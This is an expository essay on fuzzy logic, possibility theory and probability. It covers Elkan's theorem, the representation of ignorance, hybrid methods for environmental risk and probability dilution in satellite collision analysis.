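An ordinary calculation of expected value leads to the same choice, so the example doesn't show that probability theory leads to bad decisions. Suppose that pure water is worth 1 to the traveller, swamp water 0.9 and death −100. The bottle of swamp water is then worth 0.9, and the other is worth 0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × (−100) = −8.09. The traveller does have to know what each label means and trust whoever drew the membership curve. If the curve measured the share of water in the bottle, a mixture of 91% water and 9% cyanide would get the same label as the swamp water.

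### Calculating with degrees of truth

Logicians worked with more than two truth values decades before Zadeh. The three best-known systems with degrees from 0 to 1 are Łukasiewicz logic, Gödel logic and product logic. All three are truth-functional, so the degrees of A and B are enough to calculate the degree of any compound of the two. If A has degree a = 0.8 and B has degree b = 0.5, the results are:

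| | Łukasiewicz | Gödel | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | max(0, a + b − 1) = 0.3 | min(a, b) = 0.5 | ab = 0.4 |
| If A, then B | 1 − a + b = 0.7 | b = 0.5 | b/a = 0.625 |
| Not A | 1 − a = 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The formulas for "if A, then B" apply when a is larger than b; otherwise, "if A, then B" has degree 1. In each logic, the degree of "if A, then B" is the highest one that gives a result no greater than B's degree when combined with A's degree using that logic's "and". In Gödel and product logic, "not A" has degree 1 if A is completely false and 0 otherwise.

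Some law of classical logic fails in each system. When A has a degree of 0.8, "A and A" has a degree of only 0.6 in Łukasiewicz logic, and "not not A" has a degree of 1 in Gödel logic. Łukasiewicz logic has a second "and", which takes the minimum of the two degrees. Using it gives Zadeh's rules for fuzzy sets, under which "A and not A" can be partly true.

When a word is vague, a contradiction can reasonably be true to some degree. A man of 1.75 m might be tall to degree 0.5 and not tall to degree 0.5, and giving "tall and not tall" a degree of 0.5 is at least an intelligible way to describe a borderline case.

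### Why belief doesn't work this way

Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel, in a comment that appeared with Elkan's *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), gave an example in which the minimum rule for "and" fails for degrees of belief. John Doe's plane has crashed somewhere remote, and there is no news of survivors. We might give "John Doe is alive" a degree of 0.5, and so give "John Doe is dead" 0.5 as well. The rule then gives "John Doe is both dead and alive" 0.5, but we know this is false, however little we know about the crash.

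Dubois and Prade's argument against using the maximum and the minimum together for possibility also applies to belief in any yes-or-no statement A. If A has degree x and "not A" has degree 1 − x, then "A and not A" has degree min(x, 1 − x). That degree must be 0 because "A and not A" is impossible, so x can only be 0 or 1.

Replacing the minimum with another formula doesn't help. Suppose that some function f gives the degree of "A and B" from the degrees of A and B, and that we give heads and tails a degree of 0.5 each. "Heads and heads" is the same statement as "heads", so f(0.5, 0.5) must be 0.5. But "heads and tails" is impossible, so f(0.5, 0.5) must also be 0, and a function can't have two values for the same inputs.

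If we know only the probabilities of A and B, now written a and b, we can conclude only that P(A and B) lies between max(0, a + b − 1) and min(a, b). With 0.8 and 0.5, it lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and it equals 0.4 if the events are independent. These are the three results for "A and B" in the table above. The Łukasiewicz formula is correct if the events overlap as little as possible, the minimum if one event contains the other, and the product if they are independent. Since the overlap differs from pair to pair, no single formula is correct for all pairs.

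De Finetti distinguished degrees of truth from degrees of belief in the 1930s. In their 2001 paper *Possibility theory, probability theory and multiple-valued logics*, Dubois and Prade blame later disputes on confusing the two. They point out that ordinary two-valued logic already contains a representation of belief that isn't truth-functional. Given some premises, we can prove a statement, refute it or do neither, in which case it is unknown. "Unknown" can't be treated as a third truth value, because the status of a compound statement isn't determined by the status of its parts. If "it will rain" and "the bus will be late" are both unknown, then "it will rain or the bus will be late" is usually unknown too, but "it will rain or it won't" is certain even though both of its parts are unknown. Dubois and Prade identify this representation of belief with the all-or-nothing version of possibility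 theory. They conclude that a truth-functional treatment of belief at worst reduces to plain truth and falsehood, and at best can express very little.

### Elkan's theorem and the replies

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist in San Diego, applied a similar argument to fuzzy logic itself. He assumed Zadeh's rules for "and", "or" and "not", and added that logically equivalent statements have the same degree of truth. He then considered two ways of writing "if A, then B":

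- not (A and not B)
- B or (not A and not B)

Elkan proved that if fuzzy logic always gives the same degree of truth to statements that are equivalent in classical logic, then for any A and B, the degree of B equals either the degree of A or 1 minus it. There are then at most two degrees of truth, and if any statement is completely false, they are 0 and 1.

The assumption fails if Mary is 30. "Mary is over 60" (A) then has degree 0, and "Mary is young" (B) has degree 0.5 on Zadeh's curve. The first formula gives 1 − min(0, 0.5) = 1, and the second gives max(0.5, min(1, 0.5)) = 0.5. Zadeh replied that we can get from the first formula to the second only by assuming that "Mary is young or not young" is completely true. This is the law of excluded middle, which fuzzy logic rejects for vague statements. Dubois, Prade and Smets, also replying to Elkan, made the same objection and added that no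 serious work on fuzzy sets had ever assumed full classical equivalence. A reviewer of *Elkan's theoretical argument, reconsidered* (2001) called the result an "almost obvious fact". *On Elkan's theorems* (Bělohlávek and Klir, 2007) clarified it with simple proofs more than a decade after it appeared.

The objection is right, but Elkan answered that a programmer simplifying rules to make a program faster could easily replace one of these formulas with the other, which can change a fuzzy system's conclusions. Rejecting excluded middle isn't enough to prevent the collapse either, because intuitionistic logic also rejects that law, and its equivalences still leave only two degrees of truth. A fuzzy system has to give up many equivalences that don't look like excluded middle.

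Elkan also disputed what the commercial success of fuzzy logic proved. Nearly all the successful products were controllers for machines such as camcorders and car transmissions. These controllers typically had fewer than 100 rules and never used one rule's conclusion as another's premise, and engineers tuned the numbers in them until the controllers worked. Elkan searched databases of more than 1.3 million papers and found no report of an expert system in regular use that relied mainly on fuzzy logic to reason about uncertainty. Dubois, Prade and Smets named five such systems, including RUM, the program behind MARS. Elkan answered that the only published application of RUM was a prototype, and that the medical program Cadiag-2 was still in clinical trials.

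Elkan's example of uncertain reasoning was less convincing. He defined a watermelon as something red inside and green outside, and supposed that the evidence for "red inside" had a strength of 0.5 and the evidence for "green outside" 0.8. Fuzzy logic gives "watermelon" a strength of 0.5, but Elkan thought it should be higher because the two findings support each other. Dubois, Prade and Smets pointed out that probability doesn't allow this either, since the probability that two statements are both true is never higher than that of the less probable one. A green rind may well make a red inside more likely, but then the 0.5 for "red inside" should go up.

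Serchuk, in *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic*, rejects Elkan's distinction between controllers and expert systems, along with the supposed paradox. But he argues that this doesn't justify using fuzzy logic for vagueness, and that fuzzy logic's supporters still have to give a reason for using it this way.

### Vagueness as uncertainty about meaning

Cheeseman thought probability could already do the job. He defined vagueness as uncertainty about meaning, which a probability distribution over possible meanings can represent. Dubois and Prade accepted this definition and showed how it can produce a fuzzy set. Suppose that there are three possible meanings of "young", each with a different upper age limit:

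| Meaning of "young" | Probability | Includes age 22? | Includes age 28? | Includes age 35? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25 | 0.3 | Yes | No | No |
| Up to 30 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Up to 40 | 0.2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chance that the meaning includes this age | | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |

An age's degree of membership is the total probability of the meanings that include it. For age 28 this is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, the same as on Zadeh's curve. The probabilities can be the shares of speakers who use each limit, or one person's degrees of belief about what a speaker means. Because the intervals are nested, we can also recover the probabilities by subtracting memberships, as with the causes of the rocket failure. If some speakers use intervals that aren't nested, such as 15 to 30, the membership curve is only an approximation.

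In the responses that Clark and colleagues published, Jim Baldwin describes the same idea as a vote. Everyone must either accept or reject 28 as "young", and the membership of 28 is the share who accept it. Elkan similarly suggested that the degree to which a height of 1.80 m is tall could be the probability that people would label someone of that height as tall, given no other information.

These proposals need to be clear about which event has the probability. Cheeseman took the membership of 28 in "young" to be P(young | 28), the probability that Mary is young given that she is 28. Dubois and Prade objected that if "young" has one fixed meaning, such as "up to 30", this probability can only be 0 or 1. A value of 0.7 makes sense if the event is that a speaker calls a 28-year-old young, or that the speaker's cut-off is 28 or higher. The 0.7 is then a degree of belief about language, since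 Mary's age is known.

A probabilist can reinterpret other kinds of membership in the same way. Decision theory usually starts from a fixed list of the possible states of the world. In *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, Dominitz and Manski (2026) borrow Zadeh's term for a different purpose, letting a state belong to this list by degrees. The degrees don't have to sum to 1, so a decision maker can raise one without lowering any other, which is impossible with probabilities. They note that a committed probabilist could use a probability distribution over candidate lists and treat a state's degree as the probability that the state is possible at all. They don't adopt this view, because they want a theory that also works for people who can't form credible probabilities.

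### What cut-offs leave to fuzzy logic

Both accounts of "young" can give Mary, who is 28, a value of 0.7, but they give different values to compound statements. Any cut-off makes her either young or not young, so the chance that a speaker counts her as both is 0. Zadeh's rules give "Mary is young and not young" a value of min(0.7, 0.3) = 0.3.

Suppose that 70% of speakers would call Mary young and 60% would call her tall. The share who would call her both is 60% if everyone who calls her tall also calls her young, 42% if the two judgements are independent, and 30% if they overlap as little as possible. The probabilistic account therefore needs information about how people's cut-offs for different words are correlated. It explains where degrees of membership could come from, but it doesn't support the minimum as a general rule for "and".

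B. Chandrasekaran, who also commented on Elkan's article, doubted that supporters of the minimum could defend it by appealing to how people judge compound descriptions. He cited the anthropologist Willett Kempton's work on how people classify objects such as cups and mugs as a reason to think that people don't follow the rules of fuzzy sets.

Cut-offs also fit a population of speakers better than they fit one person. A speaker who calls Mary "fairly young" may have no hidden age cut-off, and is describing Mary rather than predicting what other people would say. The speaker couldn't give that answer in Baldwin's vote, where everyone must choose yes or no.

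Some uses of degrees don't involve uncertainty about meaning at all. Dubois, Prade and Smets give the rule "the taller you are, the heavier you are". In fuzzy logic we can treat this rule as true of a person if his degree of "heavy" is at least as high as his degree of "tall", and false otherwise. Controllers use degrees to blend rules. Suppose that a heater should run at 100% power when a room is cold and at 40% when it is mild, and that an accurate thermometer shows a temperature that is cold to degree 0.2 and mild to degree 0.6. A common method takes the weighted average:

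(0.2 × 100 + 0.6 × 40) ÷ (0.2 + 0.6) = 55% power.

The weights measure how closely the temperature resembles a typical cold or mild one. A survey of speakers could have supplied them, but the heater's power needs to change smoothly with the temperature, which doesn't require guessing what anyone means by "cold". The need for smooth changes supports using graded categories in controllers, but it isn't evidence for any particular rule for "and".

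### Combining the two

Degrees of truth and degrees of belief can appear in the same calculation. Zadeh proposed in 1968 that the probability of a *fuzzy event*, such as picking a young person at random, is the average degree of membership, weighted by probability:

P(young) = Σ μ(x) p(x),

where μ(x) is the membership of age x in "young" and p(x) is the probability of that age. Suppose that an office has ten employees, and that we pick one at random:

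| Age | 22 | 28 | 35 | 45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of employees | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Membership in "young" | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 |

The probability of picking a young employee is 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.52. If the memberships come from speakers' cut-offs, this is also the chance that a random speaker would call a random employee young. But this number combines vagueness with chance, so an office where everyone is young to degree 0.52 would have the same result as one where 52% of the staff are 22 and the rest are 45.

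Dubois and Prade also calculate the probability of each age when we learn only that the chosen employee is young. They multiply the age's original probability by its membership in "young" and divide by P(young). Age 28 then has a probability of 0.28/0.52, or about 0.54, and age 22 has 0.2/0.52, or about 0.38. If we don't know the ages in the office, we have only Zadeh's possibilities, which are 0.7 for 28 and 1 for 22. The most possible age is 22, but the most probable is 28 because the office has twice as many 28-year-olds as 22-year-olds.

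Hájek, Godo and Esteva (2013) combine the two theories the other way round in *Fuzzy logic and probability*, a mid-1990s paper that went online late. (Petr Hájek is not the Hájek who wrote about the reference class problem.) They start with a yes-or-no statement A, such as "it will rain", and add the vague statement "A is probable", whose degree of truth they set equal to the probability of A. If the probability of rain is 0.8, "it will rain" is still either true or false, but "rain is probable" is true to degree 0.8.

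If the probability of an event is treated as the degree to which "the event is probable" is true, a truth-functional logic can be used without making belief truth-functional. For one toss of a fair coin, "heads is probable" and "tails is probable" are each true to degree 0.5. If "and" takes the minimum of the two degrees, "heads is probable and tails is probable" is also true to degree 0.5. "Heads and tails together are probable" is a separate statement and has degree 0, because it is about an impossible event.

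Hájek and colleagues use Łukasiewicz logic because its formula for "if" contains addition and subtraction, which they need to express the rules of probability. One of their axioms makes "A or B is probable" equivalent to

if (if A is probable, then A and B together are probable), then B is probable.

This is the addition rule in another form. Suppose A has probability 0.5, B has 0.4, and both together have 0.2. The inner "if" has degree 1 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and the whole statement has degree 1 − 0.7 + 0.4 = 0.7. The usual form of the rule gives the same result for "A or B", since 0.5 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.7. They prove that the degrees satisfy all their axioms if and only if they form a probability measure.

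The logic also works with incomplete information. Suppose that "rain is probable" is true to degree at least 0.8, and that "it is probable that either it won't rain or the organisers will cancel the match" is true to degree at least 0.9. The logic then proves "a cancellation is probable" to degree 0.8 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.7. This is the lowest probability of a cancellation that the premises allow, and Hájek and colleagues prove that the highest degree their logic can establish always equals the lowest probability the premises allow.

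Setting the degree of "probable" equal to the probability is a choice, and everyday usage may not follow it. Few people would call a 30% chance of rain "probable" even to degree 0.3. The system also applies "probable" only to yes-or-no statements, so it doesn't fully cover Zadeh's example, "it is very likely that Mary is young". To handle that example, we could calculate the probability of the fuzzy event "young" and then apply a second curve, for "very likely", to the result.

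Zadeh gave Elkan a harder problem of this kind. If X is small, Z is very likely to be large, and if X is large, Z is not likely to be large. How likely is Z to be large if X is medium? Zadeh said that conventional expert systems couldn't solve it. He admitted that fuzzy methods could require a lot of computation, and that the probabilities they produced could be too vague to be informative. Neither rule covers a medium X, so any precise answer depends on an assumption about how the probability changes between small and large values of X.

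## How does each represent missing information?

Dubois and Prade compare two coins. Nobody has tossed the new coin or examined its balance, while the tested coin has landed heads in exactly half of a million tosses. Most people would give heads a probability of 1/2 in both cases. Dubois and Prade accept that the next toss is equally uncertain for both coins, but we know far more about the tested one. We have no evidence about the new coin, so a few tosses could teach us something about it, whereas more tosses of the tested coin would add almost nothing to what we know.

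In possibility theory, heads and tails each have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0 for the new coin, because we know nothing against either. If we read these degrees as upper and lower probabilities, the probability of heads could be anything from 0 to 1. For the tested coin, the upper and lower probabilities of heads are both 1/2. The gap between the two bounds measures our ignorance, and it is 1 for the new coin and 0 for the tested coin.

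But the bounds for the tested coin are not degrees of possibility and necessity, since at least one of Π(heads) and Π(tails) must equal 1. Converting the tested coin's probabilities into possibilities gives both sides a 1, as with the dice player's fair die. A program that stored only possibility distributions over heads and tails would therefore confuse the two coins, as would one that stored only P(heads). Dubois and Prade distinguish the coins by putting weights on sets of outcomes, as in Smets's transferable belief model. The new coin has a weight of 1 on the set {heads, tails}, and the tested coin has 1/2 on {heads} and 1/2 on {tails}. Probability and possibility measures are both special cases of this scheme.

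The tested coin is also a problem for the proposal in *The Geometry of Knowing* (Jah, 2026) that a possibility distribution could turn into an ordinary probability distribution as evidence accumulates. This would happen when Π(A), N(A) and P(A) became equal for every event A. For the tested coin, Π(heads) and Π(tails) would then both have to be 1/2, which no possibility measure allows. The three measures can be equal only if every event has a probability of 0 or 1.

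### Ignorance about a horse race

Dubois and Prade also argue that no single probability can stand for ignorance. Suppose we know nothing about a horse race, and we give every statement we are ignorant about the same probability c. Then "horse 4 will win" and "a horse with an even number will win" both have probability c. Horse 4 is one of the even-numbered horses, so the addition rule gives

P(an even-numbered horse other than 4 will win) = c − c = 0.

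Our ignorance would make us certain that horses 2, 6 and 8 will lose. The value of c doesn't change this, and a low value creates another problem by making us nearly certain that horse 4 will lose. In possibility theory, all three statements can have a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0.

A probabilist would reply that we should list the horses before assigning probabilities. If there are eight, each has a probability of 1/8, so an even-numbered winner has a probability of 1/2, and an even-numbered winner other than horse 4 has a probability of 3/8. Dubois and Prade agree that this works for dice, which have a known number of faces. But the builders of an expert system often can't list every alternative in advance, and an expert may describe alternatives that overlap. If we only distinguish between horse 4, the other even-numbered horses and the odd-numbered horses, equal probabilities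 give an even-numbered winner 2/3 instead of 1/2. Adding "all other possibilities" to the list doesn't solve the problem, because there is no reason to give this entry the same probability as a named alternative.

How we divide up the possible states of the world can reverse a decision. *Decisions under Ignorance* (2023) gives an example with two options and two states. The first option has a utility of 8 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, and the second has utilities of 1 and 7. If the states are equally probable, the first option has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4. But if we split state 2 into two states that differ only in some irrelevant detail, and give all three states a probability of 1/3, the second option has the higher expected utility, by 5 to 4.

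Possibility theory handles a longer list better, because if a ninth horse enters the race, we can give it a possibility of 1 without lowering that of any other horse. Some conclusions still have to change. For example, the necessity of "One of horses 1 to 8 will win" falls from 1 to 0.

### Indifference on different scales

The rule of giving equal probabilities to alternatives when we have no reason to favour any of them is the *principle of indifference*. It goes back to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. The physicist Edwin Jaynes extended it in 1957 with the principle of *maximum entropy*. The entropy of a distribution is

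H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

which measures how unpredictable the outcome is. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with a 0.9 probability of heads has 0.47 bits. Jaynes's principle is to choose the distribution with the highest entropy among those that fit our information. With no information beyond the list of outcomes, this gives them equal probabilities. If we also know that the average roll of a die is 4.5, the probabilities rise from about 0.05 for a one to about 0.35 for a six.

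Maximum entropy doesn't distinguish the two coins, because both have an entropy of 1 bit. Dubois and Prade say that some of its supporters confuse representing what we know with making a decision. Entropy measures how little reason we have to bet on one outcome over another, and that is the same for both coins.

A further difficulty arises with continuous quantities. Von Mises imagined a mixture of wine and water about which we know only that it contains at most three times as much of one liquid as of the other. What is the probability that it contains at most twice as much wine as water? The answer depends on which quantity we spread the probability over evenly:

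| Quantity with a uniform distribution | Range | "At most twice as much wine" means | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine divided by water | 1/3 to 3 | At most 2 | 0.63 |
| Water divided by wine | 1/3 to 3 | At least 1/2 | 0.94 |
| Share of wine in the mixture | 1/4 to 3/4 | At most 2/3 | 0.83 |

In the first row, for example, the ratios from 1/3 to 2 cover a length of 5/3 in a range of length 8/3, which is a share of 5/8.

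A distribution that is flat on one scale is not flat on the others, because converting between scales stretches some parts of the range and compresses others. If the ratio of wine to water is uniform between 1/3 and 3, the ratio v of water to wine has the density 3/(8v²). This density is 81 times as high at 1/3 as at 3, so someone who claims to know nothing about one ratio implicitly favors low values of the other. Dubois calls this effect "ignorance produces information" in *Positioning belief functions among uncertainty theories*.

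Defenders of the principle reply that the symmetries of a problem can identify the right scale. Here, swapping the names of the liquids shouldn't affect our probabilities, which rules out a uniform distribution over either ratio. But a uniform distribution over the share of wine passes this test, and so does one over the logarithm of the ratio. They give 0.83 and 0.82, so we would need a further reason to choose between them, such as knowledge of how someone mixed the liquids.

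The *vacuous* possibility distribution, which gives every value a degree of 1, is the same on every scale. To convert a possibility distribution from x to y = f(x), we give each y the highest degree of any x that maps to it, so if every x has a degree of 1, every y does too. "At most twice as much wine as water" therefore has a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0 whichever quantity we use.

Norton (2008), in *Ignorance and Indifference*, uses indifference and changes of description to argue that no probability distribution represents complete ignorance. He keeps the principle of indifference but gives up the rule that degrees of belief add. In his account, a completely ignorant person has the same degree of belief in every outcome that is neither certain nor impossible, whether broad or narrow. "Horse 4 will win" and "an even-numbered horse will win" would then have the same degree of belief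 without implying anything about the other horses.

The advantage of the vacuous distribution doesn't always carry over to possibility distributions that express some knowledge. Suppose we think equal amounts of wine and water are the most plausible mixture, and we let possibility fall in a straight line from 1 at that point to 0 at each end of the range. A mixture with twice as much wine as water then has a possibility of 0.5 if we draw the lines on the scale of wine to water, but 0.25 if we draw them on the scale of water to wine. The choice of scale again affects the answer, because a straight line on one scale is a curve on the other.

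### A distribution over chances

A Bayesian can represent the difference between the two coins using only probability. She assigns a probability distribution to each coin's unknown chance of heads, θ. This distribution could be uniform from 0 to 1 for the new coin, while for the tested coin it has a sharp peak at 0.5. The probability of heads on the next toss is the mean of the distribution, which is 0.5 in both cases.

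Suppose that each coin now lands heads ten times in a row. Someone who starts with a uniform distribution and sees h heads in n tosses gives the next toss a probability of heads of

(h + 1)/(n + 2).

For the new coin, ten heads in ten tosses give 11/12, or about 0.92. For the tested coin, we add the ten heads to the 500,000 heads in the earlier million tosses, which gives 500,011/1,000,012, or about 0.500005. The distributions also lead to different bets before anyone tosses either coin again:

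| | New coin | Tested coin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of heads on the next toss | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Standard deviation of θ | 0.29 | 0.0005 |
| Probability that the next ten tosses are all heads | 0.091 | 0.001 |
| Probability of heads after one more head | 0.67 | 0.5000005 |
| Probability of heads after ten more heads | 0.92 | 0.500005 |

The Bayesian would pay about 9 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the new coin lands heads ten times in a row, but only a tenth of a cent for the same ticket on the tested coin.

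She can also calculate the value of a trial toss. Suppose she wins a dollar if she correctly predicts a toss. Without a trial, the bet is worth 50 cents for either coin. If she first sees one toss of the new coin and bets on the side that came up, her probability of winning is 2/3, so the trial is worth about 17 cents. A trial toss of the tested coin is worth almost nothing. So Dubois and Prade's criticism applies to a single probability of heads, but not to a distribution over chances.

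The Bayesian still has to choose a distribution for the new coin, and this raises the problem of scale again. Someone who gives a uniform distribution to θ², the chance of two heads in a row, gives heads a probability of 2/3 before the first toss. Requiring the distribution to treat heads and tails alike sets this initial probability at 0.5, but doesn't determine how quickly she should learn. With a density proportional to 1/√(θ(1 − θ)), which puts more weight near 0 and 1, her probability of heads after ten heads in a row is 0.95. If she instead starts as though she had already seen nine heads and nine tails, it is 0.67.

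A possibility distribution over the chance of heads, θ, can also distinguish the coins. For the new coin, every value of θ has a possibility of 1. For the tested coin, we can use the relative likelihood from the million tosses, which is 1 at θ = 0.5, about 0.14 at 0.501 and about 0.0003 at 0.502. Both theories can therefore represent the difference, but only if they describe each coin's chance of heads rather than just the outcome of the next toss. The possibilistic version doesn't require a prior distribution for the new coin, but it doesn't give a price for a bet.

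### Choosing without a ranking

The main drawback of representing total ignorance in this way is that it doesn't give a single fair price for a bet. Suppose a ticket costs 40 cents and pays a dollar if the new coin lands heads. With a probability of 1/2, the expected gain is 10 cents, so a buyer who cares only about expected gain should take it. With a possibility of 1 and a necessity of 0, the expected gain could be anything from a loss of 40 cents to a gain of 60 cents. The possibility distribution gives no reason to prefer buying or not buying, so either choice is defensible.

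Some choices remain easy. A free ticket that wins if any even-numbered horse wins is at least as good as a free ticket on horse 4 with the same prize, because it wins whenever the other does. Both tickets have a possibility of winning of 1 and a necessity of 0, so we have to compare them in each possible world to see this. In most real choices, each option is better in some worlds and worse in others. To rank such options, a possibility theorist has to add a decision rule, such as choosing the option with the best worst case.

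### Risk calculations with both kinds of uncertainty

Many practical problems involve both quantities that vary and quantities that somebody doesn't know. Dubois contrasts the daily rainfall in Siena, which varies, with the birth date of the president of Brazil, a constant that many people know only roughly. Records can provide frequencies for the rainfall, where the uncertainty is aleatory, but statistics on other presidents' birth dates would not help much with the birth date, where the uncertainty is epistemic.

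Risk analysts usually handle both variability and ignorance with *Monte Carlo simulation*. A computer draws a random value for each input, calculates the result, and repeats this many times to produce a distribution of results. Ferson and Ginzburg (1996) argue in *Different methods are needed to propagate ignorance and variability* that analysts should use probability only for variability, and use intervals for ignorance.

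In *What Monte Carlo Methods Cannot Do*, Ferson (1996) asked risk analysts on a mailing list what can be said about A × B if we know only that A lies between 0.2 and 0.4 and B lies between 0.3 and 0.5. About two-thirds of the 55 respondents answered that the product lies between 0.06 and 0.2. Almost a third recommended a probabilistic method, and most of these gave A and B uniform distributions. If A and B are also independent, the product is much more likely to be near the middle of its range than near either end, and the probability that it lies in the top tenth is only about 1.3%. Nothing in the question supports such a low figure, since A and B could both be at their highest values.

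In another of Ferson's examples, A lies between 0.2 and 0.3, and B varies with a known distribution whose median is 5. In a simulation with a uniform distribution for A, the product of A and B is below 1 about 15% of the time. If A is actually 0.2, the product is below 1 whenever B is below 5, which is half of the time. An analyst who reported 15% could seriously underestimate how often the product is too low.

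Plain intervals ignore any knowledge that some values in the range are more plausible than others. Guyonnet, Dubois and colleagues (2003), in *Prise en compte de l’incertitude dans l’évaluation du risque d’exposition*, used a *hybrid method* that keeps this knowledge, and applied it to cadmium in polluted soil. Baudrit, Dubois and Guyonnet (2006), in *Joint propagation and exploitation of probabilistic and possibilistic information in risk assessment*, developed the approach further. It gives probability distributions to the inputs that vary and possibility distributions to the inputs that are poorly known:

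1. Draw a random value for each input that has a probability distribution.
2. Choose a level λ between 0 and 1. For each of the other inputs, take the interval of values with a possibility of at least λ.
3. Find the lowest and highest results that these intervals allow.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other levels, which gives a possibility distribution for the result.
5. Start again with new random values, and repeat this many times.

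Each round gives the event of interest a possibility and a necessity. Their averages over all the rounds are the upper and lower probabilities of the event.

Dubois and Guyonnet (2011), in *Risk-informed decision-making in the presence of epistemic uncertainty*, illustrate the method with an invented case in which people drink water containing 1,1,2-trichloroethane, a solvent that may cause cancer. The health authority tolerates an additional lifetime cancer risk of 10 in a million. All the distributions are triangular, with a peak at the central value:

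| Input | Lowest | Central | Highest | Type of distribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solvent in the water (micrograms per litre) | 5 | 10 | 20 | Probability |
| Duration of exposure (years) | 10 | 30 | 50 | Probability |
| Water drunk (litres per day) | 1 | 1.5 | 2.5 | Possibility |
| Days of exposure per year | 200 | 250 | 350 | Possibility |
| Cancer risk per unit of daily dose | 0.02 | 0.057 | 0.1 | Possibility |

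The risk is the product of the five inputs, with the solvent in milligrams per litre, divided by a body weight of 70 kg and by the number of days in 70 years.

Suppose one round draws 10 micrograms per litre and 30 years. At level 1, the other inputs have their central values, and the risk is 3.6 in a million. At level 0.5, the risk lies between 1.8 and 7.9 in a million. Just above level 0, the intervals cover almost the whole range of each input, and the risk lies between 0.7 and 14.7 in a million. The upper end passes the limit of 10 in a million at a level of about 0.32. In this round, exceeding the limit therefore has a possibility of 0.32, and staying below it has a necessity of 0.68 and a possibility of 1.

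Over 100 rounds, Dubois and Guyonnet found that the probability of staying below the limit was between 62% and 100%. An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation, with probability distributions of the same triangular shapes for all five inputs, gave 95%. That figure, which might persuade the authority to accept the risk, depends on treating the three poorly known inputs as independent random quantities. High values of one input then often coincide with low values of another, so extreme results are rare. But if the cancer risk per unit of dose is really 0.1, it doesn't vary from one draw to the next.

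The 62% also depends on the assumption that the possibility distributions are triangular. If the analysts had known only the ranges of the three poorly known inputs, the same calculation would have given a lower bound of about 13%. Dubois and Guyonnet defend the triangular shape because its upper probabilities cover every single-peaked probability distribution with the same range and peak, but the analyst still has to be right about the peak.

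Baudrit and Dubois (2005), in *Comparing methods for joint objective and subjective uncertainty propagation*, point out that using the same level λ for every poorly known input also assumes that the sources of information about those inputs are completely dependent. The resulting bounds therefore don't always contain the answer we would get if the inputs were independent random quantities.

A range from 62% to 100% may not be enough for an authority to decide whether to accept the risk. Dubois and Guyonnet suggest taking more measurements if there is time and money. Otherwise, they combine the optimistic and pessimistic curves into a "confidence index". With a weight of 1/3 on the optimistic curve and 2/3 on the pessimistic one, the index for staying below the limit is 80%. The weights are subjective, but the authority chooses them after seeing how much the missing information matters.

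A Bayesian could also keep the two kinds of uncertainty apart by running one simulation inside another. The outer simulation draws values for the poorly known inputs, and the inner one uses them to calculate what share of people would exceed the limit. This is the same idea as putting a distribution over a coin's chance of heads. Ferson and Ginzburg object that nested simulation often requires assumptions that analysts can't justify, because the outer simulation still needs a probability distribution for each poorly known input.

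Baudrit and Dubois applied the hybrid method and three related ones to a former ironworks in southern France with lead in the soil. A consulting company had proposed cleaning the soil to 300 milligrams of lead per kilogram. Baudrit and Dubois examined whether a child living there after this clean-up would absorb more than the World Health Organization's limit of 3.5 micrograms per kilogram of body weight per day. They used a probability distribution for the children's body weight, and possibility distributions for the lead left in the soil, the amount of soil a child swallows and the share of it swallowed indoors. A purely probabilistic calculation gave a 30% chance of exceeding the limit, which might have been reason enough for a stricter clean-up target. The other methods showed that the chance could be much higher, and Baudrit and Dubois recommended a stricter target.

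## Can probability mislead about a fixed but unknown fact?

When two satellites are about to pass close to each other, their paths already determine whether they will collide. Operators know those paths only from noisy tracking data, so their uncertainty is epistemic. They usually express it as a probability of collision, and move a satellite if it is too high. But as tracking gets worse, this probability eventually falls, even when the satellites are on a collision course. In *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017) argue that the same fault can appear whenever we infer an unknown quantity from data and express the result as a probability distribution.

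### Why noisier tracking lowers the probability of collision

The standard calculation treats the satellites as spheres and considers the moment when they are closest. Let R be the sum of their radii, so they collide if their centres come within R of each other. Let D be the distance between them estimated from the tracking data, and let S be the standard deviation of the error in each direction. The calculation centres a bell-shaped distribution with spread S on the estimated relative position. The probability of collision is the share of this distribution where the centres are within R of each other. *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2016) notes that this is the Bayesian answer with a flat prior, which treats all relative positions as equally probable before the tracking data.

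Suppose that R is 10 m and D is 50 m:

| Tracking error S | Probability of collision |
|---|---|
| 16 m | 0.2% |
| 35 m | 1.5% |
| 200 m | 0.12% |
| 1,600 m | 0.002% |

With an error of 16 m, a direct hit is about three standard deviations from the estimate, so a collision is improbable. A larger error spreads the distribution so that more of it covers the collision zone. Beyond about 35 m, increasing the error mainly spreads the same total probability over a larger area, so less of it falls within the zone's fixed 10 m radius. Engineers call this *probability dilution*.

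Balch and colleagues accept the mathematics, and point out that the result would make sense if the paths themselves varied. Suppose two satellites are on course to collide, and the operator of one can only fire a faulty thruster in a random direction. A stronger push makes a miss more likely. But recalculating the paths with worse data doesn't change where the satellites go, so it doesn't make a miss more likely.

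For any given tracking error, the highest possible probability of collision comes when the data suggest a direct hit. It is then

1 − exp(−R²/2S²).

If S is ten times R, the calculated probability of collision is at most 0.5%. Whatever the data, an analyst who trusts this calculation will therefore be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Ratios above ten are common, because satellites are usually a few metres across and tracking errors are usually hundreds of metres.

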